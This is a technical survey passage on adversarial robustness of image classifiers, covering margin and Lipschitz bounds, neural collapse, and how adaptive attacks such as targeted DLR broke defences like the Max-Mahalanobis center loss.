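A logit margin of 3 with a Lipschitz constant of 10 guarantees an input margin of 0.21. Multiplying every logit by five raises the logit margin to 15 and the constant to 50, so the guaranteed input margin is still 0.21.

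Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2025), in *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, prove that a network can also multiply all its feature margins by any positive number without changing any prediction, if the last layer compensates. This multiplies the width of each class's cluster by the same number, so rescaling alone cannot improve a loss that requires clusters to be both compact and well separated. The researchers use this to argue for combining the two requirements. But the ratio of cluster width to separation describes only the training images, and does not determine how the features change when someone alters a pixel.

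Both bounds are conservative. The Lipschitz constant is the most that the network stretches distances anywhere, so an image in a region with less stretching may have a much larger input margin. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) notes that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for large networks. Multiplying the largest stretch of each layer gives an upper limit that is quick to compute but usually too large to be useful. For example, if each of 18 layers at most doubles distances, the limit is 262,144.

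### The stretch in a Max-Mahalanobis network

The Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss fixes the scale of the features, so here the bound gives concrete numbers. With ten classes, a feature at its own centre lies about 7.45 from the nearest boundary. Changing all 3,072 input values by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74 .$$

If an attack succeeds on an image whose feature starts at its centre, the network must therefore stretch distance by a factor of at least 4.3. If the feature starts 2 away from its centre, a factor of 3.1 may be enough. Pang and colleagues' own attacks succeeded on most test images, so stretches of this size must be common unless many test features start far from their centres.

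The task doesn't obviously require so much stretching. Two pictures that differ by a quarter of the pixel range in every value are 13.9 apart. Mapping them to centres 14.9 apart requires an average stretch factor of only about 1.1.

But the MMC loss does not favour the function with the gentler slope. Suppose an image is a single number, with a cat at 0 and a dog at 10, and their target features are −7.45 and 7.45. A straight line reaches both targets with a slope of 1.49. Another function could rise from −7.45 to 7.45 between 0 and 0.1, with a slope of 149, and then stay flat until 10. The MMC loss is zero for both functions, but the cat's input margin, its distance from the decision boundary, is 5 with the first and 0.05 with the second. Adversarial training would penalise the second function, because moving the cat to 0.1 puts its feature exactly on the dog's centre.

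### Two pairwise losses

This problem arose in differential training, which applies a loss to pairs of images. The logistic loss did not widen the network's input margin, but the squared loss did. Nar and colleagues, who ran the experiments, point out that the logistic loss does nothing to keep the Lipschitz constant of the feature map small. The squared loss also gave large input margins for a network with one hidden layer on a synthetic problem, where cross-entropy left the boundary extremely close to the points.

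For their partial explanation, that a squared error favours functions with a small Lipschitz constant, they cite earlier work by Nar and Sastry on step sizes, which suggests a possible mechanism. Let $f$ be the score difference for one pair and $\theta$ the weights. At a minimum of $\tfrac12(f-1)^2$, the steepest curvature of the loss is $\|\nabla_\theta f\|^2$, and gradient descent with step size $\eta$ can settle there only if

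$$\eta\,\|\nabla_\theta f\|^2<2 .$$

With a squared loss and $\eta=0.1$, the squared slope with respect to the weights must stay below 20. A logistic loss multiplies the curvature by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct order. At a gap of 10 this factor is about 0.000045, which raises the limit to about 440,000, so a squared loss rules out steep solutions that a logistic loss allows. A function whose output changes slowly with its weights often changes slowly with the input pixels too, because the two slopes share many factors, but this isn't guaranteed.

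Nar and colleagues didn't measure the Lipschitz constant under either loss, so the explanation remains a conjecture. It may extend to the MMC loss, which also replaces softmax with a squared error. If so, some of that loss's advantage over discriminant analysis could come from a smaller Lipschitz constant instead of denser features.

### Cross-entropy already gathers the training features

The argument that softmax scatters features has to face a finding of Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained three kinds of network on seven image datasets with ordinary cross-entropy, and kept going long after the networks classified practically every training image correctly. As training continued, four regularities emerged, which they call neural collapse:

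1. The features of each class gather around the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and as far apart in angle as possible.
3. Each weight vector in the last layer points in the same direction as its class mean.
4. The network comes to output the class whose mean is nearest to the feature.

For $C$ classes, the second regularity means that the cosine between any two class means approaches $-1/(C-1)$, or $-1/9$ for ten classes. Pang and colleagues compute this same arrangement in advance for their fixed centres. Training with cross-entropy approaches the arrangement even though the loss has no term that enforces it.

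Complete collapse would also answer Nar and colleagues' objection to cross-entropy, at least in feature space. If every training feature equalled its class mean and the network chose the nearest mean, the boundary between two classes would lie halfway between their means, at right angles to the line joining them. No other boundary would give a wider feature margin. Papyan and colleagues also used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which the simplest theorems about gradient descent leave out.

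Real networks only approach this state. Papyan and colleagues trained without the usual data augmentation (flipping and shifting the training images), and Nguyen and colleagues remark that zero training error is hard to reach in practice. Pang and colleagues' complaint may therefore apply to many networks when training stops, but it does not describe an inherent limit of cross-entropy.

### Does collapse bring robustness?

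Papyan and colleagues thought that a large gap between features helps to widen the gap between inputs. For each combination of network and dataset, they attacked 100 test images with DeepFool and divided the length of the smallest successful change it found by the length of the image. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, this ratio rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245. The mean is ten times the median, so a few of the 21 combinations must account for most of the average gain. An increase is also weak evidence about whether the final network can withstand a standard attack.

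Their theory concerns a different threat. They prove that the collapsed arrangement of class means is the best possible if small Gaussian noise is added to the features themselves. For unit-length means, the probability of error then falls roughly as $e^{-\beta/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and

$$\beta=\frac14\cdot\frac{C}{C-1}.$$

With ten classes, $\beta$ is about 0.28, half the square of the feature margin. The noise enters after the network has computed the features, so the theorem does not account for how much the network stretches distances when it maps pixels to features.

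Someone who blames scattering could reply that collapse has been shown on training images, while researchers measure robust accuracy on test images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) gives this reply some support. It shows that when a ResNet-18's features collapse on CIFAR-10 training images, they do not collapse in the same way on test images. In several settings, stronger collapse on the training set was even associated with worse test performance. The features of new images may therefore be as scattered as Pang and colleagues suppose.

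Attacking the training images can settle this, because their features do collapse. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, did so with a VGG network and a ResNet-18, trained for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to give collapse time to develop. They used ten steps of PGD at 8/255. After an untargeted attack, the features of each class no longer gathered around a mean, and the means were no longer at equal angles to each other.

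In a targeted attack, Su and colleagues aimed equal numbers of images at each wrong class, so that an uneven choice of targets could not distort the result. The features landed close to the mean of the target class, at a slightly different angle, rather than stopping just past the decision boundary. There they formed a new, fairly tidy cluster.

Such a move is about twice as long as the distance to the boundary. On the scale of the MMC centres, its length would be 14.9, and a perturbation of length 1.74 could cause it only if the network stretched distance by a factor of at least 8.6. The comparison is rough, because Su and colleagues measured angles and cross-entropy doesn't fix the length of the features. But compact, evenly separated classes clearly did not protect even the images used to form them.

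### Collapse under adversarial training

Su and colleagues then trained the same designs on images perturbed with PGD. These networks also collapsed, though less tightly. The class means of the unaltered training images were evenly spaced, as were those of the perturbed images, and the two sets of means coincided. Classifying by the nearest class mean was also robust.

This evidence suggests that a network is more robust when it maps an image and its perturbed version to nearly the same features. Measuring compactness only on unaltered images doesn't reveal whether a network does this, because the features of ordinary and adversarially trained networks can both look compact on those images.

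A second comparison suggests that strong collapse isn't necessary for robustness either. Su and colleagues found much less collapse in networks trained with TRADES, which penalises changes in the predicted probabilities, although these networks fitted the training data equally well. Yet TRADES networks are about as robust as PGD-trained ones, and more robust in several comparisons. Limiting how far the output moves under attack evidently matters more than how closely the features of different images agree.

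All of this concerns training images again, and Schmidt and colleagues found that robustness on those often does not carry over to new pictures.

Su and colleagues also examined the layers of the ordinary networks. In the early layers, the features of attacked images still clustered by class to some extent, and a classifier that chose the nearest class mean often identified these images correctly. This stopped working in later layers, which is consistent with the stretch building up from layer to layer. The result does not make the early layers a defence, because the attack targeted the final output, and an attacker who knew about the early-layer classifier would target that instead.

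### Replacing the last layer

If the fault lay in how the last layer uses the features, replacing that layer might fix it. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, argues that the usual linear layer is more sensitive to changes in the features than a classifier based on Euclidean distances to class centres. On this view, the linear layer's sensitivity lets it distinguish similar classes but also makes it easy to attack.

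Wang compares relative changes. If a perturbation $e$ shifts the feature vector $z$, the score $w^\top z$ changes by the fraction

$$\frac{\|e\|\,|\cos\gamma|}{\|z\|\,|\cos\theta|},$$

where $\gamma$ is the angle between $e$ and $w$, and $\theta$ the angle between $z$ and $w$. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the angle $\theta$ averaged 66.8° for the correct class and 90.0° for the others. At angles near 90° the denominator is close to zero, so the fraction is very large. The distance to a centre is never close to zero for a wrong class, and its relative change stays small.

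The predicted class depends on differences between scores, not on relative changes, so a score can double from 0.01 to 0.02 without affecting the prediction. With one centre per class, a nearest-centre classifier is also linear, because the term $\|z\|^2$ in the squared distances is the same for every class. Switching to such a classifier on given features can therefore only move the flat decision boundaries, and in a fully collapsed network it would hardly move them at all.

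Wang's first experiment compared two ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training and set up identically except for the classifier. The network whose classifier used distances kept high accuracy at small perturbations that made the other's accuracy collapse. But the two networks learned different features, so the difference may come from training rather than the decision rule. The result also rests on a single attack from AutoAttack, and changing the form of the scores can weaken such an attack without making the network more robust.

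The full method adds a new classifier to networks that are already adversarially trained. It combines long-term class centres with temporary ones, which it computes from the current batch using the original classifier's predictions. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy rose by 1.6 to 5.6 percentage points for four such networks, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1.1 to 2.5 points. The largest gain was from 58.0% to 63.6%, and the most robust of the four went from 74.1% to 76.4%. On CIFAR-100 the gains were 0.4 to 1.8 points. On ImageNet, replacing the original linear classifier with a plain distance classifier lowered robust accuracy from 58.3% to 55.1%. The full method's gain there came from using distances together with its way of building centres.

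Wang acknowledges that the temporary centres obscure the gradient, and reports that a version with only temporary centres had no real robustness. Wang therefore attacks two substitutes, the original linear classifier and a smoothed copy of the new one, and also runs the gradient-free Square Attack on the real model. This is more careful than running PGD alone, but attacks built on substitutes may miss weaknesses of the real model. The prediction for a picture also depends on the other pictures in its batch, which the usual definition of robust accuracy does not account for.

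### Random noise is a much weaker test

Nguyen and colleagues do try to limit how far a change in the input moves the features, but they train with random noise. Their loss pulls each feature to within $\delta_v$ of its class centre and pushes each centre at least $\delta_d$ away from the boundaries. If both terms reach zero, every training feature has a margin of at least $\delta_d-\delta_v$. A further term pulls the features of noisy images to within $\delta_v$ of the class centres of the unaltered images.

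They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.06, about 15/255, and tested it on new noise. The table gives accuracies as percentages. Stability training is an earlier method that pulls each noisy image towards its own unaltered version.

| Training | Unaltered images | Noise of 8/255 | Noise of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.73 | 87.73 | 64.93 |
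| Cross-entropy on unaltered and noisy images | 91.48 | 91.15 | 90.06 |
| Stability training | 91.13 | 91.26 | 89.12 |
| Nguyen and colleagues' loss | 92.67 | 92.61 | 91.15 |

Most of the gain at the higher noise level comes from simply training on noisy images. The new loss adds about one point there and avoids the usual drop in accuracy on unaltered images. On road photographs with missing patches, it reached 94.1% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for ordinary training. These results are useful for cameras in bad conditions, but the main experiments don't include adversarial attacks.

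The cross-entropy row shows that random noise is a much weaker threat than an adversarial attack. Noise with a standard deviation of 16/255 has a Euclidean length of about 3.5, twice that of the longest perturbation an attacker may use at 8/255. The ordinary network still classified 65% of the noisy images correctly, whereas such networks classify almost no images correctly under PGD at 8/255.

A linear score $w^\top x$ shows why an image can keep its class under random noise but lose it under a much smaller attack. Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of 3,072 values mostly cancels out, so the score changes by a standard deviation of $\sigma\|w\|_2$. An attacker who changes each value by $\varepsilon$ can choose every sign to push the score the same way, which changes it by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. For $\varepsilon=\sigma$, this is up to 55 times as much. If the noise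 has a standard deviation of 16/255 and an image's score is three of the score's standard deviations from the boundary, the image keeps its class in 99.9% of noise samples. If all the weights have the same size, an attacker can still change its class by altering each pixel value by 0.87/255, less than one step on the usual 0–255 scale.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that if noise rarely moves an image's features far, the loss surface around that image has low curvature. They present this as a reason to expect robustness, and they found less curvature around images that the network classified reliably under noise. However, the curvature of cross-entropy also shrinks around correctly classified images when the logits become very large, even if the boundary has not moved, so low curvature does not reliably indicate a large input margin.

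### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

A feature or logit margin guarantees an input margin when the network's design limits how much it can stretch distances. Béthune and colleagues study networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. They keep each layer's weight matrix orthogonal and replace the ReLU with an activation that sorts values in pairs. Neither operation can increase the distance between two points, so the whole network cannot either.

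With two classes, such a network needs only one score $f(x)$, whose sign gives the class. Moving the image by $r$ changes the score by at most $r$, so no change shorter than $|f(x)|$, the image's certified radius, can alter the prediction. For several classes, the bound derived above gives a certified radius equal to the logit margin divided by $\sqrt2$. Covering every change of up to 8/255 per pixel value would require a radius of 1.74 and therefore a logit margin of 2.46.

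Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius larger than the budget. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy that no later attack can reduce, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. Computing it takes one ordinary pass through the network.

Béthune and colleagues use the rescaling argument to dispute the common assumption that the constraint makes networks too weak for difficult tasks. Dividing any network's outputs by its Lipschitz constant gives a function that has a Lipschitz constant of 1, makes the same decisions and keeps the same input margins. To demonstrate this, they trained a constrained network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which it could only memorise.

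They trace much of the poor accuracy in earlier work to the loss. An ordinary network can always reduce cross-entropy by enlarging its logits, but a constrained network can't, because the distances between images limit its scores. The scale inside the loss then becomes an important choice. For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$ the loss is

$$L_\tau=\log\left(1+e^{-\tau y f(x)}\right).$$

Béthune and colleagues call $\tau$ the temperature, although it multiplies the score, while the temperature of a contrastive loss divides it.

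A small example shows the trade-off that $\tau$ controls. Nine cats are at 0 on a line, a dog is at 10, a cat is at 11 and nine dogs are at 21. A positive score means "cat". The function $10.5-x$ has slope −1 everywhere and misclassifies the two middle animals. A zigzag function that falls to −0.5 at 10, rises to 0.5 at 11 and then falls again, always with a slope of size 1, classifies all twenty correctly but reduces the radius of the other eighteen.

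| | Straight function | Zigzag function |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Certified radius of the outer 18 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Average loss with $\tau=0.1$ | 0.342 | 0.361 |
| Average loss with $\tau=1$ | 0.097 | 0.047 |

The straight function has the lower loss at the small temperature. At the larger one, the outer animals contribute almost nothing to the loss, so the comparison depends on the two difficult ones. For very small $\tau$ the loss is approximately $\log2-\tau y f(x)/2$, so training maximises the average certified radius, with errors counted as negative radii. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can be almost as inaccurate as guessing, even when the two classes do not overlap. As $\tau$ grows, the minimiser approaches the best possible accuracy on the training data, but the risk of overfitting also grows. They describe an ordinary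 network as roughly the case of infinite $\tau$.

Other losses offer the same choice. The hinge loss, $\max(0,m-yf(x))$, ignores every image with a score beyond $m$ on the correct side. With $m=0.5$ the zigzag function has zero loss, while with $m=20$ the straight function wins. A third loss, which Béthune and colleagues call HKR, adds the two aims explicitly:

$$L_{\text{HKR}}=-yf(x)+\alpha\max(0,m-yf(x)).$$

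Increasing $\alpha$ shifts the balance from a large average radius towards accuracy. On CIFAR-10, changing the parameters of these losses produced networks ranging from accurate ones with small radii to less accurate ones with large radii.

A small constrained network with well-chosen parameters reached 88.2% validation accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, without batch normalisation or ResNet shortcut connections. That is several points below ordinary networks, and the settings that give the highest accuracy differ from those that give the largest radii. The constraint must also be built in from the start, so it cannot protect a network that is already trained, as Nguyen and colleagues object.

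## Do models trained only with a new loss withstand attacks designed for them?

Most of the losses described so far have no certified accuracy, and the evidence for them comes mainly from attacks that their inventors chose. When other researchers attacked some of these defences, accuracy at the usual perturbation budget fell to almost zero.

### How a training loss can mask the gradient

The Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss uses fixed centres, and with ten classes the squared distance between any two of them is about 222. To attack such a network through the cross-entropy, we first need logits. The natural choice is the negative squared distance from each centre:

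$$h_i=-\|z-\mu_i^*\|_2^2 .$$

If a feature lies exactly on its own centre, the correct logit is 0 and the other nine are −222. Softmax then gives each wrong class a probability of about $10^{-96}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores these probabilities as 0 and that of the correct class as exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the probability vector minus the one-hot label, so all ten entries are exactly zero.

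Each PGD step uses only the sign of the gradient, so a gradient of $10^{-40}$ changes a pixel as much as a gradient of 1 does. But if the gradient is exactly zero, the step leaves the pixel unchanged.

The cross-entropy gives an attack no gradient to follow over a large region. If the feature moves a fraction $t$ of the way from its own centre to a wrong one, the logit gap shrinks to $222(1-2t)$. The probability of the wrong class rounds to zero until the gap falls below about 104, which happens 27% of the way there, or about 4 units from the feature's own centre.

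Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on the CIFAR-10 model that looked about twice as robust under AutoAttack's first attack as under all four. Almost every entry of its gradient was exactly zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective against this model without changing its predictions. Gradient masking had exaggerated the model's robustness, although it still classified 40% of test images correctly under every attack.

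### Two rounds of attacks on the Max-Mahalanobis center loss

Pang and colleagues attacked their network using the MMC loss itself. SPSA, a gradient-free attack, did about as well as PGD, so they concluded that the robustness did not come from gradient masking.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They mistakenly state that nobody had tested the MMC network with adaptive attacks, but their own attack was much stronger than those of Pang and colleagues.

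The MMC network's largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. Defensive distillation, an earlier defence, had produced similarly extreme logits, and Carlini and Wagner broke it in 2016 by dividing the logits by a large constant. Doing the same to the MMC network lowered its accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. Even this small drop suggested that the original attack was not working properly, because the division leaves every prediction unchanged and should not help an attack that already works.

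The symmetry of the centres may explain why division was not enough. When a feature is at its own centre, all nine wrong classes have the same logit, so increasing the cross-entropy moves the feature towards all of them equally. Because the ten centres add up to zero, the combined direction is towards the origin, which is 10 units away, while the boundary with any single wrong class is only 7.45 units away.

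Tramèr and colleagues therefore dropped softmax from the attack. For each wrong class $i$ in turn, they searched for the perturbation that minimises

$$\|Z(x+\delta)-\mu_i^*\|_2^2 ,$$

and counted the image as misclassified if any of the nine searches succeeded. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

### Why the original tests missed the failure

Pang and colleagues' targeted attack had already minimised this distance, apart from a factor of one half, and left 26.6% accuracy, but it aimed at one target label per attack. An image that PGD cannot get classified as a ship may still be easy to get classified as a dog. If each target worked on 73.4% of images, independently of the others, trying nine targets would leave about seven images in a million correctly classified. Real successes are not independent, and Tramèr and colleagues don't report how many steps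 they used, so the number of targets may not explain the whole difference.

The untargeted attack had a more basic fault. It pushed the feature as far as possible from its own class centre, in any direction. Suppose the cat centre is at (−7.45, 0) and the dog centre at (7.45, 0), so the boundary is the vertical line through zero. Moving a cat's feature from its centre to (0.1, 0) changes the predicted class and raises the MMC loss to 28.5. Moving it to (−7.45, 10) instead raises the loss to 50 but brings the feature no closer to the boundary, so an attack that maximised the loss perfectly would make this move and fail to change the class.

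Tramèr and colleagues call an attack loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and they found inconsistent losses in several of the evaluations they examined. The appendix of Pang and colleagues' paper describes a better objective, which is half the squared distance to the nearest wrong centre minus half the squared distance to the correct centre. This difference is zero exactly at the decision boundary. For PGD, however, the main text gives only the distance from the correct centre as the untargeted objective.

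The agreement between SPSA and PGD, each run for ten steps, was weaker evidence than it seemed. The gradient is probably misleading if a gradient-free attack finds many more errors than PGD, but if both find about the same number, both may be too weak. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, also left 35.8% accuracy on a deeper MMC network that other attacks broke completely.

### An attack loss that ignores the scale of the logits

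Croce and Hein broke the MMC network without designing anything for it. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides one difference between logits by another. If $h_{(1)}\ge h_{(2)}\ge\dots$ are the logits in descending order, the version aimed at a target class $t$ is

$$\text{DLR}_t=-\frac{h_y-h_t}{h_{(1)}-\tfrac12\left(h_{(3)}+h_{(4)}\right)} .$$

The attack increases this value, which becomes positive only when the target's logit exceeds that of the correct class. Adding a constant to all the logits, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, does not change the model's decision. It does not change the loss either, because an added constant cancels in both differences and a multiplied one cancels in the ratio.

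Suppose the correct logit is 0, the target's is −200, and the next two are −210 and −230. The loss is −200/220, or about −0.91, and dividing every logit by 100 does not change it. Its slope with respect to the target's logit is 1/220, or about 0.0045, whereas the cross-entropy's slope is about $10^{-87}$, which the computer stores as zero.

The denominator averages the third and fourth logits because, with the third logit alone, the ratio would equal 1 whenever the correct class ranked first and the target third, and the attack would again have no gradient. The targeted version therefore needs at least four classes.

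The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy, in per cent, of four defences that Croce and Hein tested. The second column gives the originally reported robust accuracy, as they list it. The cross-entropy and DLR attacks both use the version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Defence | Originally reported | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
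| MMC loss | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Prototype conformity loss | 32.32 | 8.16 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 33.91 | 0.28 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Ensemble diversity (budget 0.02) | 30.4 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 88.55 | 0.00 |

The budget is 8/255 except in the last row, where it is about 5/255. The third defence, which Chan and colleagues published in 2020, trains the network so that its gradient with respect to the pixels looks like a natural image. The fourth uses several networks that vote together and adds a term to their loss to make them disagree about the wrong classes.

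The cross-entropy attack barely reduced the MMC network's accuracy, which was 93.52% on unaltered images. This network was a ResNet-110, so the 31.4% is not the same measurement as the 24.8% that Pang and colleagues reported for a ResNet-32.

The same four attacks lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network by only three percentage points, from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%. The attacks therefore don't defeat every network, so the collapse of the other networks can't be explained that way.

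### Attacks that stopped too early

The prototype conformity loss failed for a simpler reason than MMC. The cross-entropy attack alone reduced its accuracy to 8.16%, so the gradient was mostly usable and the original attack, ten PGD steps of a tenth of the budget each, had just been too weak. (The 32.32% in the table matches neither the 27.2% that Mustafa and colleagues gave for the loss alone nor their 46.7% with PGD training, so it may refer to another network or attack.)

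The inventors of the ensemble diversity method had used the same number of steps and the same step size, and Tramèr and colleagues measured what this choice had concealed. They attacked the published ensemble at a budget of only 0.01, less than a third of the usual one, and strengthened the attack one change at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Originally reported | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
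| 50 steps instead of 10 | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel–Bethge attack added | 5% |
| Brendel–Bethge attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. The first four changes needed only more computation and a better step size.

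Two results in the original evaluation could have raised suspicion. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble appeared more robust than an adversarially trained network, with 30.4% accuracy against 27.8%. BIM also tended to cause more errors than PGD, although the two differ only in their starting points. The inventors had tried several attacks, but BIM, PGD and PGD with momentum are so similar that if one fails, the others probably will too.

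### Codewords as targets

Some defences replace the usual one-hot labels with codewords, which are longer lists of numbers, one for each class. Saito and Roy (2018), in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, gave each class a codeword of 128 random numbers between −1 and 1. They trained a network with squared error to output the codeword of the correct class. The network predicts the class whose codeword is nearest to its output. This method is similar to the MMC loss with random centres.

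They reported very high accuracies under attack. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.1, about three times the usual one:

| Training | FGSM, one step | BIM, 10 steps of 0.05 | PGD, 40 steps of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 19.3% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| Squared error, one-hot labels | 66.6% | 24.0% | 60.8% |
| Squared error, codewords | 60.4% | 39.0% | 83.9% |

Forty steps of PGD found fewer errors in the codeword network than one step of FGSM, so PGD evidently got stuck. Robust accuracy at this budget is at most 39.0%, less than half the accuracy measured under PGD. The attacks used the squared distance from the correct codeword as their objective, which has the same fault as the objective of the untargeted attack on MMC.

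The ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack left about 58% accuracy under every setting Saito and Roy tried. The attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, so it should eventually succeed on nearly every one. However, it treats the largest output as the predicted class, which is incorrect for codewords. Saito and Roy recognised this and wrote a version that compares distances to the codewords. They report that their network was still more robust than an ordinary one.

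Neither Croce and Hein nor Tramèr and colleagues tested this network. The attack that broke MMC would need almost no change to target it, since the attack could pull the network's output towards each wrong codeword in turn.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a related defence by Verma and Swami (2019), in which many small classifiers each predict one bit of a codeword. Its reported accuracy was 57% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. They first noticed that it supposedly kept almost 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker with that budget can turn every picture the same uniform grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes.

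The cause was in the code, which squeezed each output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, applied softmax and then took another logarithm for the cross-entropy. Rounding errors in these steps ruined the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary steps and attacked the logit margin instead, which brought accuracy below 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when they targeted each of the nine wrong classes, with five random starts each, and accepted a success at any step.

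### Flattening the wrong probabilities

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2019) keeps softmax but replaces cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. Guided complement entropy also evens out the probabilities of the incorrect classes, and a "guided" term balances the two aims. If a ten-class model gives a cat picture a probability of 0.9 for cat, the loss is lowest when the remaining 0.1 is spread evenly over the other nine classes, rather than going mostly to dog.

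Chen and colleagues call this "adversarial defense for free" because it needs no extra training procedure. They report better robustness and better accuracy on unaltered images than with cross-entropy, and they also report gains when they combine it with adversarial training.

Models trained with this loss should be tested with targeted attacks. If all the wrong classes have the same probability, an untargeted attack on the cross-entropy gives them equal weight, much as it does for a feature on an MMC centre. With no preferred class to move towards, the attack may take a longer route than necessary. Targeting each wrong class separately would avoid this problem. Croce and Hein did not test a defence that uses this loss either, nor did Tramèr and colleagues.

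### What remains of the gains

The MMC loss may have more than doubled the input margin, even though its robust accuracy at 8/255 was zero. Pang and colleagues also measured the average Euclidean length of the smallest change that the Carlini–Wagner attack found to cause any misclassification. It was 0.07 for cross-entropy, 0.17 for the MMC loss and 0.63 for a network adversarially trained with cross-entropy. These lengths are upper limits on the margin, because a better attack might find smaller changes.

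Both distances are still far below 1.74, the largest Euclidean change allowed by the usual budget of 8/255 per pixel value. If the boundary is nearly flat around the image and the slopes for the pixel values vary like Gaussian random numbers, an attacker who may change every value must change each by about 1/44 of the Euclidean distance. That is roughly 0.4/255 for cross-entropy and 1/255 for MMC. An attacker with the usual budget would defeat both networks on almost every image, but one with a budget of 0.7/255 might defeat only the cross-entropy network.

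The conversion is crude, since it gives 3.6/255 for the adversarially trained network, although about half of that network's test images withstood PGD at 8/255. But even doubled, the estimate for MMC is far below the usual budget. The lengths in Pang and colleagues' own results were therefore hard to reconcile with 24.8% robust accuracy.

The MMC network also did better than the cross-entropy network in tests without an attacker, where gradient masking can't inflate the results. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05, the MMC network classified 69.3% of images correctly, compared with 52.0% for cross-entropy. With random rotations of up to 30 degrees, the figures were 87.2% and 83.5%. Saito and Roy found that training with squared error gave much smaller upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant than training with cross-entropy, which fits Nar and colleagues' conjecture about squared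 losses.

However, the feature-density explanation has lost most of its support. Pang and colleagues based it on the accuracy of MMC networks with random and optimal centres under PGD. If better attacks reduce the accuracy of such networks to zero, the difference between random and optimal centres may only reflect how well each arrangement hinders PGD in particular. The same doubt applies to the advantage of MMC over discriminant analysis.

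Tramèr and colleagues found that most of the thirteen defences they studied did not improve robustness even partially. They allow that some versions of the techniques they broke might still improve it.

### Checks for a new loss

These failures suggest several checks for anyone who proposes a new training loss:

1. Use an attack loss that is highest for misclassified images. The logit margin with its sign reversed is a simple choice. The distance from the correct centre is not suitable.
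2. Multiply and divide the logits by constants inside the attack. If the measured accuracy changes, the attack was not working properly at one of the scales.
3. Aim at every wrong class separately. Against Ding and colleagues' MMA network, the DLR attack left 50.3% accuracy in its untargeted form with five random starts and 41.7% in its targeted form.
4. Increase the number of steps and random starts, and vary the step size, until accuracy stops falling.
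5. Compare the attacks with one another. A single step should not find more errors than many steps, and accuracy should fall to the level of guessing when the budget reaches half the pixel range.

The choice of attack loss can matter more than the search method. Croce and Hein tested PGD attacks on 43 models. With cross-entropy, the best standard form of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8%. Adjusting the step size automatically lowered this to 54.0%, and also replacing cross-entropy with the DLR loss lowered it to 48.5%.

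In April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity recommended starting the attack with cross-entropy and then switching to DLR in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*. Their improved version also starts the DLR phase with a few steps that push each image away from the class with the tenth-highest logit, which on CIFAR-10 is the least likely class. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, untargeted attacks left 70.3% accuracy with cross-entropy, 68.2% with DLR and 67.4% with the improved combination. The targeted DLR attack left 67.3% but took seven times as long. Starting with DLR and switching to cross-entropy worked less well, leaving 69.6%.

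They tested only networks that were already robust, where the cross-entropy gradient is usable. On an MMC network, the first phase would probably contribute nothing, so the attack would depend entirely on the DLR steps.

AutoAttack includes most of these precautions, but its fixed settings can still miss errors. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, built sets of attacks automatically by repeatedly adding the attack, with a chosen number of steps, that fools the network on the most additional images per step. They built the sets on two adversarially trained networks, then applied them without adjustment to 45 leading defences from RobustBench. For 29 of these, they found a lower robust accuracy than the best earlier evaluation.

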